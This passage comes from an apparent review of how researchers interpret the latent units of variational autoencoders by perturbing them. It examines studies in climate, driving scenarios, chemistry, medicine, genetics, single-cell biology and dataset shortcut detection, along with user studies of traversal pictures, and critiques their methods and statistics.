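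In the Pacific model, some units that encode El Niño do not control the usual El Niño temperature pattern. Unit 1 has a correlation of 0.82 with a standard El Niño index, and raising it warms the eastern Pacific, as expected. Unit 17 has a correlation of −0.81, but perturbing it warms some areas and cools others instead of changing one broad region. The unit has a larger effect on radiation. Replacing its encoded value with its mean or zero changes the reconstructed radiation by about 14% of the radiation's spatial variance, more than replacing any other unit does.

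In the data, units 1 and 17 tend to change together. Their correlations with the same index are 0.82 and −0.81, so their correlation with each other must be −0.33 or lower. Shifting unit 17 alone leaves out the changes in unit 1 that usually accompany it, so it may not produce the normal La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, that unit 17's correlation alone would suggest.

The researchers also kept one unit at its encoded value, fixed all the others at either 0 or their means, and measured the spatial variance of the decoded map. Unit 1 alone produced nearly 70% of the full reconstruction's temperature variance when the others were at 0, but about 20% when they were at their means. They suggest that setting the units to 0 takes the decoder further from the encoded data than using their means does.

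Another reason could be that the calculation never subtracts the base output. If the map decoded from all zeros already varies from place to place, that variation counts towards every unit's share, even if the unit does nothing. Subtracting the base map before calculating the variance would leave only the unit's own effect. The slope maps avoid this problem because adding a constant to every value does not change a slope. The researchers found broadly similar slope maps with either baseline.

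### A test protocol for driving scenarios

Car makers use generative models to produce traffic situations for testing driver-assistance systems. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) proposes a protocol that measures what the units of such a model encode and what they control.

Their main example is a ten-unit VAE trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways. Each manoeuvre is recorded as another car's sideways position and speed at 100 points in time. The car enters the test vehicle's lane, leaves it or crosses several lanes, each to the left or right, which gives six types. During training, an extra term made unit 0 represent the type, while the other nine units were free.

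The researchers reduce each manoeuvre to 12 physical quantities, such as its starting speed, final position and duration, so every decoded output has a numerical description. This description has errors because it assumes constant acceleration within each of three phases. That assumption fits the recorded speeds poorly, with average R² values between −0.18 and 0.33 for the six manoeuvre types. A weak response in acceleration may therefore come from the measurement instead of the decoder.

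The first test predicts the quantities from the encoded units. A linear regression on all ten units predicted the starting and final positions and speeds with R² of at least 0.94. It predicted the durations of the three phases with R² of at most 0.11, but a small neural network reached 0.46 to 0.66, so the units encode timing. No single unit predicted any of the durations with R² above 0.06.

Good prediction does not prove that the VAE has learned anything special, because principal components can also predict well. The best single principal component predicted the overall change in speed with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the best VAE unit, although the VAE did better on starting and final positions.

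The next step tests whether the units control the output, because the decoder might not use information that a regression can find. Starting from the average latent vector of the training data, the researchers moved one unit at a time across a range of three standard deviations in either direction, decoded the results, and correlated the shift with each physical quantity. Four units had correlations between 0.71 and 0.87 with at least one quantity. The other six had none above 0.39.

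The researchers also fitted curves to the responses. When they pooled all the manoeuvre types, they used polynomials of degree four, but R² was only 0.34 to 0.77. Within a single type, degree one to three was enough. For example, a straight line described how the final position responded to unit 9 for cars leaving the lane to the left, while cars crossing several lanes needed a cubic.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that the decoder responds nonlinearly and that steering has to be calibrated for each type. If so, a traversal from the overall average would not predict what the same shift does to a particular manoeuvre. The differences between types point in that direction, but the pooled results are weaker evidence, because they closely match the results of the prediction test:

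| Unit | Quantity | R² for prediction from the unit | Square root of that R² | Reported traversal correlation | R² of the pooled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting position | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Not listed |
| 4 | Change in speed | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 5 | Starting speed | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 9 | Final position | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

With one predictor, the square root of R² is the size of the predictor's correlation with the quantity in the encoded data. All four traversal correlations equal this value to two decimal places. The limit of 0.39 for the other six units also matches, because it is the square root of 0.15, their highest R² in the prediction test. A real traversal from one point would probably not give these values, because the other units add no scatter and a nearly linear decoder would give correlations close to 1. The researchers most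 likely calculated the correlations from the encoded manoeuvres, which would mean they measured encoding twice.

The pooled curves also fit almost no better than a straight line. For unit 4 and the change in speed, a straight line and a degree-four polynomial both have an R² of 0.51, so the unexplained variation must come mostly from the other units and not from curvature in unit 4's effect.

Such scatter can appear even when the unit's effect is the same at every base point. Suppose the final position is 0.8h₉ + 0.6u, where u combines the other units, and h₉ and u are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A linear fit of position against h₉ has an R² of 0.64, yet raising h₉ by 1 always adds 0.8 to the position. To detect dependence on the base point, one has to make the same shift from many manoeuvres and measure how much the resulting change in the output varies.

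Another test in the protocol compares changes, but only from the average vector. It shifts a unit by 0.2 and divides the change in each quantity by that quantity's standard deviation. Unit 5 shifted both the starting and final speed by 0.16 standard deviations, unit 4 shifted the change in speed by 0.14, and unit 9 shifted the final position by 0.11. The six weak units shifted every quantity by less than 0.1. This is better evidence that units 5, 4 and 9 control what they encode.

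The last part of the protocol tests whether a real car could perform the generated manoeuvres, using limits on tyre friction, sideways acceleration and lateral jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes. For cars crossing several lanes to the left, 84.3% of training manoeuvres passed every check, compared with 74.5% of generated ones. Jerk was the main problem, with a pass rate of 98.3% for training manoeuvres and 76.6% for generated ones. The generated manoeuvres were produced without shifting any unit, but the same checks would show whether a car could perform the manoeuvres that result from shifting one.

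### Predicting a property and steering it

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) give a clearer comparison of prediction and control, because they recalculate each property from the decoded molecules. They trained a VAE with 256 latent units on 794,403 molecules written as strings of symbols, with no chemical properties in the training objective.

They then fitted a linear regression, w·h + b, to predict a property from the latent vector h, and steered in the direction of the weights w. This changes many units at once, so it is not a one-unit probe. Like the direction from the average control to the average patient, the direction of w does not depend on how the latent space is rotated.

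Moving along w always raises the predicted property, since a shift of εw adds ε times the squared length of w to the prediction. But this follows from the regression alone, and the property of the decoded molecules may not change as predicted. Elabid and colleagues therefore decoded molecules at 100 points along each direction, starting from 50 different molecules, and calculated each one's property with standard chemistry software.

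Six properties rose steadily, including fat solubility, polar surface area and the number of non-hydrogen atoms, but the score for how difficult a molecule is to synthesise did not. The regression predicted this score with an R² of 0.64, but steering was unstable. Molecules near the starting point remained relatively easy to make, while distant ones became harder.

The researchers also checked whether their regressions relied on superficial features of the strings. The number of non-hydrogen atoms has a rank correlation of 0.976 with string length, since larger molecules have longer strings. For each property, they removed the part that four string statistics, including length, could predict, then tried to predict the rest from the latent vector. R² fell from 0.975 to 0.655 for the number of atoms, but only from 0.64 to 0.60 for the synthesis score. Yet they could steer the number of atoms,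 which depended more on string features, and not the synthesis score. The size of the drop therefore does not establish whether a property can be controlled.

Some properties have no good linear direction, even though the latent vector contains much of the information about them. A linear regression predicted the number of spiro atoms, which each join two rings at a single point, with an R² of only 0.09, while a neural network reached 0.63. A researcher could still follow the neural network's gradient, which changes from molecule to molecule.

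The failure with the synthesis score could also be due to distance. The traversals extended a distance of 150 in either direction, while a typical draw from a standard Gaussian prior with 256 latent units lies about 16 from the centre. The penalty for leaving the prior was weak during training, so encoded molecules may spread further than that, but probably not nine times as far. The synthesis score penalises rare fragments, so a long move in any direction might worsen it by producing unusual molecules. Moving the same distance in random directions would test this. If the score worsened just as much, the instability would come from leaving the familiar molecules and not from the direction that the regression found.

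## What people understand from perturbation pictures

A traversal can be accurate without helping anyone understand the unit. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested what people learn about latent units, using models whose clarity was mostly known in advance.

Two of their datasets were artificial, with five known factors each. dSprites is the set of small hearts, ovals and squares that Higgins and colleagues used. Sinelines consists of curves that add a sine wave to a straight line:

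x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The factors are the slope and height of the line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave.

For each dataset, the researchers compared a true generator, a plain autoencoder and a VAE, each with five latent units. The true generator has one unit per factor. It is the formula itself for the curves and a decoder trained on the true factors for the shapes. The plain autoencoder has no prior and mixes the factors heavily, while the VAE mixes them less. On a standard disentanglement score from 0 to 1, the autoencoder got 0.14 for shapes and 0.21 for curves, the VAE got 0.40 for both, and the true generator got 1.

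### Guessing a value or rebuilding an image

In the "single-dimension task", people saw one output and guessed whether a particular unit was low, medium or high. These levels were bands at the bottom, middle and top of the unit's range in the data, each about four percentiles wide. For reference, one version of the quiz showed traversals of the unit from five random base points, with seven images each, and another showed eight example outputs for each level. Each group of examples resembles a small sample from the unit's marginal, whereas a traversal changes only that unit. People answered two questions about each unit and learned after each answer whether they were right.

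In the "interactive reconstruction" task, people saw a starting output and a target, with one slider for each unit. They moved the sliders to make the two outputs agree by at least 90%, while a display showed the current agreement. After 30 seconds of active trying, they could skip to the next of five targets.

Ninety people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took part in the artificial-data experiment. Each combination of dataset and task (rebuilding, quiz with examples, quiz with traversals) had 15 participants, and everyone worked with all three models in random order. Three students also did some of the tasks while thinking aloud.

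The table gives the average share of targets rebuilt or questions answered correctly. Guessing at random in the quiz would give 0.33.

| Task | Data | Autoencoder | VAE | True generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | Shapes | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Rebuilding | Curves | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Quiz with examples | Shapes | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Quiz with examples | Curves | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
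| Quiz with traversals | Shapes | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.00011. At this threshold, the rebuilding task still distinguished the autoencoder from the true generator on both datasets, but no difference in the quiz was significant.

With 15 people per condition, that threshold is hard to reach, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their lack of significance. With example outputs, the true generator scored higher than the autoencoder on shapes (p = 0.01) but lower on curves (p = 0.003). A larger study might well have confirmed both differences, and the autoencoder, the most tangled model of the curves, would then have ranked as the clearest on the quiz. When people saw traversals of the curves, they also rated the autoencoder's questions easiest, at 3.7 on a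 seven-point scale of difficulty, compared with 5.0 for the true generator.

### Why the quiz went wrong

The think-aloud sessions suggest that people could answer without understanding what the units meant. One participant began by forming hypotheses about the units' meanings, then found them irrelevant to the decisions. Another matched the question to the most similar picture. This worked well for the autoencoder's curves, because the high examples all looked much alike, and so did the low ones.

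The true generator had the opposite problem, since some of its units were easy to understand but hard to read off an image. A rotation close to 0 degrees looks almost the same as one close to 360, and for a square or an oval, so does the medium value of about 180 degrees. Someone who knew that the unit controlled rotation would therefore have to guess for squares and ovals, could tell medium from low or high only for hearts, and would average about 44%. Participants scored close to 33% on rotation and on the phase of the sine wave, but close to 100% on shape, size and the slope of the line.

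Interactions between units also caused trouble. When a curve's amplitude is near zero, changing its frequency barely changes how the curve looks, so nobody can tell from such a curve whether the frequency is low or high.

The layout of the traversals also mattered. People answered almost every question about vertical position correctly but struggled with horizontal position, apparently because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. Traversals also seem harder to read than sorted examples. The researchers excluded anyone who got the practice questions wrong, which removed 29% of the people who saw traversals and 9% of those who saw examples.

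### Whether rebuilding requires understanding

In the think-aloud sessions, one student named all five units of the true generator for shapes while working on the first target. With the VAE, the same student identified the unit for size but was confused by two units that moved the shape diagonally. With the autoencoder, participants stopped trying to work out what the units meant and nudged the sliders while watching the agreement score.

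Nudging sliders without understanding them might explain part of the gap in scores between the models. Suppose two sliders change the image by equal amounts, and a person moves each in turn to get the best match. If the two effects are perpendicular, one pass through the sliders is enough. If the effects overlap with a cosine of 0.9, each further pass removes only 19% of the remaining difference, and reducing it to a tenth takes 11 passes. People would therefore score better with a disentangled model even if they didn't understand it.

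Ross and colleagues consider a related objection, that the clearer models might produce fewer different images and so leave less to search. They reply that the true generator for curves can reproduce every curve in the data and still gave the best results. This addresses the size of the search but not how easy it is to search one slider at a time. Running a simple program that adjusts one slider at a time on the same targets would show how much of the gap in results could still be due to understanding.

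Other evidence does suggest understanding. People tended to do better on later targets than on earlier ones when they used the true generator, but sometimes did worse when they used the autoencoder.

### Handwritten digits

No true generator exists for the digits, so Ross and colleagues instead compared seven models of five kinds. They assigned 15 online participants to each model, 105 in total. Each participant had seven targets, and they lowered the required agreement to 75%.

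| Model | Latent units | Targets rebuilt | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 |

InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network designed to learn meaningful units. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between units. The labelled version also has a separate input for the digit, so people could pick the right number with a button before moving any sliders, which probably explains much of its advantage.

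The ordinary VAE did no better than the autoencoder here, so its prior alone did not make the units easier to use. The difference in completion between the autoencoder and the labelled model (p = 0.0006) did not meet the significance threshold, and neither did the quiz result. A measure of the error people accumulated while working did meet it.

The researchers kept only people who rebuilt at least one target, which made the hardest model look easier than it was. They kept 42% of participants for the ten-unit autoencoder and 88% for the ten-unit labelled model. If everyone they excluded had rebuilt nothing, including them would lower the autoencoder's completion rate from 0.35 to about 0.15 and the labelled model's from 0.71 to about 0.62.

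Ten students also thought aloud while working with three of the models, five with five-unit versions and five with ten-unit versions. They could type a label beside each slider. These labels are the best evidence that people learned what units do, because students couldn't produce them just by nudging sliders. All five students who used the small labelled model described one of its units as rotation or skew. Students gave four of the small autoencoder's units a single label each and didn't label the fifth. In the ten-unit β-TCVAE, several students marked the same three units as doing nothing, so people can also find inactive units by hand.

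Students knew what some units did, but none claimed to understand every unit of any digit model. With ten units, the average rating for understanding the labelled model fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Eight of the ten students complained that the agreement score did not match how similar the images looked to them.

### Whether the pictures teach anything

The quiz measured understanding poorly, but people may still learn from traversals. Ross and colleagues designed the quiz to show one unit at a time, keep the pictures apart from the question and give feedback only after each answer. The rebuilding task did the opposite in all three respects, so comparing the two tasks cannot show which differences mattered.

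Another problem with the quiz is that people had to work out the unit's value from an output, as the encoder does, whereas a traversal shows how the output changes with the unit. A fairer question would show an image and ask which of several others would result from raising the unit's value. This would have a clear answer even for rotation, provided the step is a small turn, such as 20 degrees.

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, came closer to testing traversals within the rebuilding task. They asked 138 people to rebuild faces with one to ten sliders, using both plain and "filmstrip" sliders. A filmstrip shows five preview images along the slider, in effect a traversal from the current face, and updates whenever another slider moves. Each slider followed a principal component of the model's latent space, so it changed many units together.

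With the previews, people made an estimated 17% fewer moves and overshot the correct position less often. The gap in moves widened as sliders were added. People also chose which slider to move next instead of working down the list. With plain sliders, they at first moved further from the target while they tried out what each one did, and the previews removed this phase. People were not measurably faster or more accurate overall with the previews, but their accuracy fell slightly less with each added slider. The previews took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update, which may have hidden a gain in speed.

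People therefore got useful information from the traversals. It is unclear whether they remembered any of it, because the previews stayed on the screen and nobody had to recall what a slider did. Dang and colleagues conclude that people learned to use the sliders without necessarily being able to explain them. Removing the previews after some practice would test this. They also suggest showing the difference between the images at a slider's two ends, which would be close to the difference maps used in brain imaging. Neither they nor Ross and colleagues tested difference maps.

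A perturbation picture should also be more useful than ordinary examples, which take no work to make. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a study of 240 people, who had to work out which attributes a classifier used to tell two kinds of abstract animal apart. Some saw images made by moving along the latent direction that raises the classifier's score. Others saw ordinary images sorted by that score. The two groups did about equally well, though the images made by moving along the direction helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The direction combined many units, so the result applies only loosely to one-unit pictures. Sixt and colleagues also warn that asking people to name the property that changes, such as a smile, is too easy a test, because it does not measure what they have learned about the model.

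### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Ross and colleagues' comparison of models. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI* (Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, 2025) presents a very similar task as a game in which players turn one image into another by changing one unit of a β-VAE at a time, with a preview of each step. The researchers applied it to medical images, among others, but left tests with people, including medical professionals, for future work.

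The closest recent experiment is a pilot study in *LatentGandr* (2026), in which 15 students rebuilt images of wild animals. They used filmstrip sliders for one set of attempts. For the other, they chose a neighbourhood of similar images and then moved along directions calculated for that neighbourhood. This local method allows for a direction meaning different things at different base points. Accuracy was similar, but the local method took more moves and time. The students found both interfaces somewhat opaque, especially when one slider changed several features or two sliders had overlapping effects.

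In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) tested interaction as a way to examine a separate image classifier. Sixteen computer scientists examined the classifier with both a fixed two-dimensional map of the data and a map whose points a VAE could decode into new images. Generating images helped them reason about what would change the classifier's decision, but the fixed map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly.

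## Findings drawn from perturbed units in medicine, biology and model auditing

Researchers also use perturbation pictures as evidence about diseases, genes and datasets. For example, they find a latent unit whose value differs between patients and healthy people, perturb it, and describe the resulting change in the output as a feature of the disease.

### Grey matter in schizophrenia

Hjelm and colleagues studied 163 patients with schizophrenia and 156 healthy controls. They encoded every scan with their trained 64-unit VAE, used logistic regression to predict diagnosis from the encoded centres, and tested each unit's coefficient. For the units with p below 0.001, they published maps made by perturbing each one alone.

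The researchers reversed the sign of some maps, so the maps show where a unit acts but not whether patients have more or less grey matter there. To work that out, a reader would need the sign of the regression coefficient, reversed wherever the map was reversed, and the paper does not give it. The researchers also don't name any brain regions, reporting only that most maps looked like identifiable regions and contained little noise.

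The maps overlapped more than those from independent component analysis usually do, which Hjelm and colleagues say may or may not be a benefit. When a region appears in several maps, no single map shows how much that region differs between patients and controls. The encoded values of some units were correlated across people, even though the prior treats the units as independent. The researchers did not compare the maps with the marginal or with probes from other base points, so the paper gives no evidence that the maps describe typical scans.

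The diagnosis was not used in training, so it provides evidence from outside the model. A logistic regression on the encoded centres classified 67% of people correctly under cross-validation. With 319 people, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so this is well above the 51% that calling everyone a patient would achieve. The units clearly carry some information about the diagnosis. Hjelm and colleagues conclude that the units hold "a similar amount of information" for diagnosis, but they report no classification rate for the original scans or for independent component analysis for comparison.

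The evidence for individual units is weaker. The researchers applied a one-sample t-test to the regression coefficients. This test needs several coefficients per unit, and they do not explain where these came from. If they came from the 100 rounds of cross-validation, the test is invalid. Any two rounds share almost all their training data, so the coefficients hardly vary, and the test would understate the standard error by a factor of about 99. Nearly every unit would then pass p < 0.001, even if none were related to schizophrenia. However, the researchers report only some of the 64 units as significant, which suggests that the test may have worked differently. Repeating the whole analysis many times, with the diagnoses reshuffled each time, would give p-values that do not depend on how the coefficients were obtained.

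Another figure shows that, on the significant units, people resemble others with the same diagnosis. This adds little, since the researchers chose those units because they differed between the two groups.

### Heartbeats

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Neural networks can use it to predict conditions that doctors do not normally diagnose from an ECG, such as a heart that pumps weakly. Researchers usually explain such a prediction with a heatmap over the trace, but the heatmap does not show whether a highlighted peak matters for its height, width or shape. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) also found that common heatmap methods for ECG networks were unstable across versions of a model and depended only partly on what the network had learned.

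In *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) described each ECG by the latent units of a β-VAE, a representation they called the FactorECG. They trained the model on 1,144,331 ECGs from 251,473 patients at a hospital in Utrecht, after reducing each recording to one typical heartbeat. To see what a unit did, they varied it from −5 to 5 while holding the others at 0. Only 21 of the 32 units were needed to reconstruct the heartbeat.

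The researchers then compared the units with measurements from standard ECG software. Unit 10 had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate. A single heartbeat contains no rhythm, but the traversal shows two effects of a faster rate. The heart's electrical recovery takes less time, and the end of the previous beat comes into view. The best correlations for the other measurements were weaker, at 0.62 for the PR interval (the delay between the activation of the upper and lower chambers), −0.52 for the QT interval (the time the lower chambers take to activate and recover) and −0.47 for the width of the main spike, called the QRS complex. These comparisons make the meaning of the units more certain than that of the brain maps, because cardiologists already know what the measurements represent.

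To detect weak pumping, van de Leur and colleagues fed the units' values into a model made of decision trees. They tested it on 5,669 patients, 713 of whom had hearts that pumped out less than 35% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary neural network. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it.

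Most of the influential units changed features that doctors already associate with heart failure, such as a fast heart rate and slow conduction. Some changed the ST segment, a part of the ECG that often rises during a heart attack. The researchers took this as a warning that the model was partly detecting acute heart attacks. Patients with acute heart attacks are found in large hospitals, so the model might do worse at screening the general population. The researchers suggested that this could explain why an earlier network for the same task did worse in a population study.

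This is a good use of the pictures because it concerns what the model relies on and doesn't require ST elevation to cause weak pumping. Retesting the model without the heart-attack patients would show how much they contributed to its accuracy.

### The accuracy lost by using interpretable units

Van de Leur and colleagues concluded that explainable models need not be less accurate. Their units predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the neural network. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion when predicting death within five years. They used 1.2 million ECGs from a hospital in Boston and added 2.2 million from Brazil to help train a VAE with 80 informative units.

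| Input | Prediction model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second recording | Neural network | 0.87 |
| One typical heartbeat | Neural network | 0.84 |
| The VAE's reconstruction of that heartbeat | Neural network | 0.81 |
| Latent units | Small neural network | 0.81 |
| Latent units | Linear model | 0.76 |

The Utrecht study compared a neural network given one heartbeat with a nonlinear model given the units. In Boston, the gap between the equivalent models is only 0.03. The largest drop, from 0.81 to 0.76, comes from requiring a linear model. A linear model gives each unit one weight, so a traversal and a weight together explain how the unit affects the prediction. In a nonlinear model, the same change in a unit can raise the predicted risk for one patient and lower it for another, and the traversal does not show which effect it will have on a given patient.

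The drop from 0.84 to 0.81 occurred because the VAE discarded details of the heartbeat that helped predict death. Perturbing its units cannot show these details. Patlatzoglou and colleagues point out that they may not be medically meaningful, because pacemaker spikes and muscle activity can also correlate with an outcome.

### Genes associated with ECG units

Two 2025 studies looked for genetic variants associated with the values of ECG units. Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (*Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, 2025) adapted the Utrecht model to ECGs from 41,927 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The units kept their main meanings. Unit 10 still followed heart rate, although the correlation fell to 0.71, and unit 8 still followed the PR interval, with a correlation of 0.76. Adapting a trained model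 is an easier test of whether units keep their meanings than training a new one from a random start.

They found 170 genetic loci, or regions of the genome, associated with at least one unit. Earlier studies had not linked 29 of these loci to the ECG.

In the main analysis, 73 of the 164 loci came from 11 units whose encoded values had a variance below 0.001. These units were apparently unnecessary in the original model and would fail the usual test for an active unit by a wide margin. Yeung and colleagues standardised every unit before the analysis, which magnified these values more than 30 times. Two of the 11, units 20 and 21, were among the strongest predictors of death from cardiovascular disease, with the risk falling by about a quarter for each standard deviation.

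The associations may well be real, since inactive units can still encode information, but perturbing these units cannot explain them. Moving such a unit from −3 to 3 on the decoder's scale takes it at least 95 standard deviations from its mean in each direction, so the decoder would be generating heartbeats unlike those of any volunteer. Comparing the average recorded heartbeats of people with high and low values of the unit would be more informative.

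Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, trained a VAE on about a million ECGs from Boston. It used 20 units, and they showed each unit's effect on the ECG by moving it up to three standard deviations from its mean. In 31,118 UK Biobank volunteers, the units were associated with 65 genetic loci, and 11 standard ECG measurements were associated with 51. Of these loci, 27 were found only with the units and 13 only with the standard measurements.

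They also used a looser threshold to pick 46 loci not previously linked to the ECG, then tested them in another 18,987 volunteers. Six had an effect in the same direction with p < 0.05. If all 46 had been false positives, about one would have passed by chance, so most of the six are probably real.

One of the six is near the gene *TRIOBP* and is associated with unit 1, which has a correlation of 0.77 with the PQ interval (also called the PR interval). The researchers suggest that the gene may have a previously unknown role in the heart's electrical activity. Earlier laboratory work had shown that one form of its protein interacts with a potassium channel in heart cells. Rare variants of *SCN5A*, a gene for a cardiac sodium channel, were also associated with unit 1. Biologists already know that this gene affects conduction, so the result is a useful check on the method. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues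 recommend testing the new genes in human heart cells and zebrafish.

Three of their six new loci, near *NRP1*, *EFEMP1* and *GPC6*, are also among the new findings of Yeung and colleagues. The two VAEs were trained on patients from different countries, so these shared findings are unlikely to depend on the quirks of one model. But both genetic analyses used UK Biobank volunteers, so a peculiarity of that group could have affected both.

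### Gene activity in single cells

Single-cell experiments count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell. *Unsupervised Deep Disentangled Representation of Single-Cell Omics* (Moinfar and Theis, 2024) introduced DRVI, a VAE that splits its latent units into groups, decodes each group separately and combines the results. This design limits how much the groups can interact, so a perturbation's effect should depend less on its base point. The scvi-tools user guide *DRVI* lists cell identity, stress responses, development and treatment effects among the factors the units separate.

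The DRVI software includes a more careful perturbation than a single probe from the centre:

1. Create 100 base points by adding a little random noise to zero in every unit.
2. Move one unit through ten values from its lowest encoded value to 0, and ten from 0 to its highest.
3. Decode each shifted vector and its base point with the same noise, the same experimental batch and a total count of 10,000.
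4. Subtract the base output from the shifted output, which gives a change for every gene.

Both outputs use the same noise, which pairs them, as in the earlier estimate of marginal means. Fixing the total count keeps cells from looking different only because they contain more RNA.

The 100 base points are still close together. The noise in each unit has a standard deviation of at most 0.2, so with 128 units a base point typically lies within about 2.3 of the centre, compared with 11.3 for a draw from a standard Gaussian prior. Because the average covers only points near the centre, it could differ from the marginal mean. The developers are replacing this function with one that scores the link between units and genes directly.

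scvi-tools' *Disentangled representation learning with DRVI* demonstrates the method on immune cells from four studies of human blood and bone marrow. The model has 128 units, and biologists had sorted the cells into 16 types. If raising a unit increases genes known to respond to stress, a researcher would call it a stress unit. The support from outside the model is then earlier research on those genes and the existing cell types. Cell types are only partly independent evidence, because biologists often assign them from the activity of the same genes. Knowing what to expect can also make it easy to find. Lang and colleagues recommend interpreting their cancer units with the help of earlier studies, which found that gene activity varies mainly by tissue of origin and by biological pathway. A unit that reflected something new might then get a familiar name.

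An experiment gives better evidence because the researchers know what they changed. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) uses 13,999 blood cells from eight patients with lupus, of which 6,548 had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers immune defences, and 7,451 had not. The model encodes cell type in one group of units and the effect of interferon in another. Decoding both groups reproduced the average and variability of gene activity, but decoding the first group alone missed the variability that interferon causes.

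If the two sets of cells were otherwise handled alike, interferon caused the difference between them, and the second group of units represents interferon's effect. But the result applies to a whole group of units, and the thousands of cells came from only eight people.

### Shortcuts in image collections

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but has nothing to do with the task. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone relies on a classifier trained on it. They train a β-VAE on the images without labels, then find the units that best predict the label. A person looks at traversals of those units and decides whether each shows a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

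The researchers rank the units in two ways. The first scores each unit by the Wasserstein distance between its encoded values for the two classes that differ most. This is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The second trains a linear classifier on all the units and scores each unit by the sum of the absolute weights the classifier gives it.

Both rankings depend on each unit's scale. Doubling all of a unit's values doubles the first score and halves the weights needed for the same predictions. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation before computing the rankings would remove this dependence.

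They tested the method on five image datasets and one dataset of speech recordings converted to images. The table gives the position of the shortcut unit in each ranking.

| Label to predict | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weight | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fake speech | Silence at the start | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Hair colour | Gender | 3 | 3 | 32 |
| Group of digits | Colour | 1 | 1 | 32 |
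| COVID-19 in chest X-rays | Patient's position | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Quality of lemons | Zoom level | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Water birds or land birds | Background | 2 | 3 | 32 |

In every dataset, a person would have found the shortcut by looking at the top three units. This result is limited because five of the six shortcuts were already known, including two that researchers had planted. Every dataset had a shortcut, and the study does not report how many people judged the traversals or whether they agreed, so it does not show how often a judge would mistake a legitimate feature for a shortcut.

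The only new discovery came from photographs of lemons. Among 2,533 photographs, those of bad lemons tended to be close-ups, and moving unit 2 from one end of its encoded range to the other changed the zoom. Müller and colleagues found the same pattern in the 27 real photographs with the lowest values of the unit and the 27 with the highest, so the finding does not depend on the decoder. Anyone who perturbs a unit can make this check if they still have the data.

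In the X-rays, the traversal changed both the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs at once. The positive and negative scans also came from different collections, so any difference between the collections could predict the label. The traversal gives good reason to suspect that position contributes to the unit's predictive power, but it does not show how much comes from position and how much from the lungs.

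The method finds shortcuts that a classifier could use, but it doesn't show whether a particular classifier uses them. For comparison, Müller and colleagues made heatmaps for separate classifiers. On lemons, the heatmaps for good fruit often highlighted the background, which fits the zoom shortcut. On faces, they highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes and did not reveal gender as a shortcut. To test whether a classifier relies on zoom, one could crop the photographs so that every lemon appears the same size, then measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls.

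### From a unit to a feature, and from a feature to a cause

All these studies use a two-step argument. A unit's encoded value is associated with an outcome, and shifting the unit changes a visible feature in the decoder's output. These findings alone don't show that the feature is associated with the outcome, let alone that it causes it.

Even a conclusion about association can be wrong. Suppose the volume of a brain region is h₁ + 2h₂, and patients average 0.5 higher than controls on unit 1 but 0.5 lower on unit 2. The region is then smaller in patients by 0.5 on average, because unit 2 has the stronger effect. Yet unit 1 is higher in patients and raising it enlarges the region, so someone who looked only at unit 1 would conclude that the region is larger in patients. The error arises because patients and controls differ in both units, whereas the perturbation changes only one.

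Measuring the region in the original scans would reveal the mistake, which is why the ECG measurements and the real photographs of lemons are useful evidence. Elabid and colleagues could likewise check their decoded molecules with chemistry software, but nobody can diagnose schizophrenia from a decoded scan.

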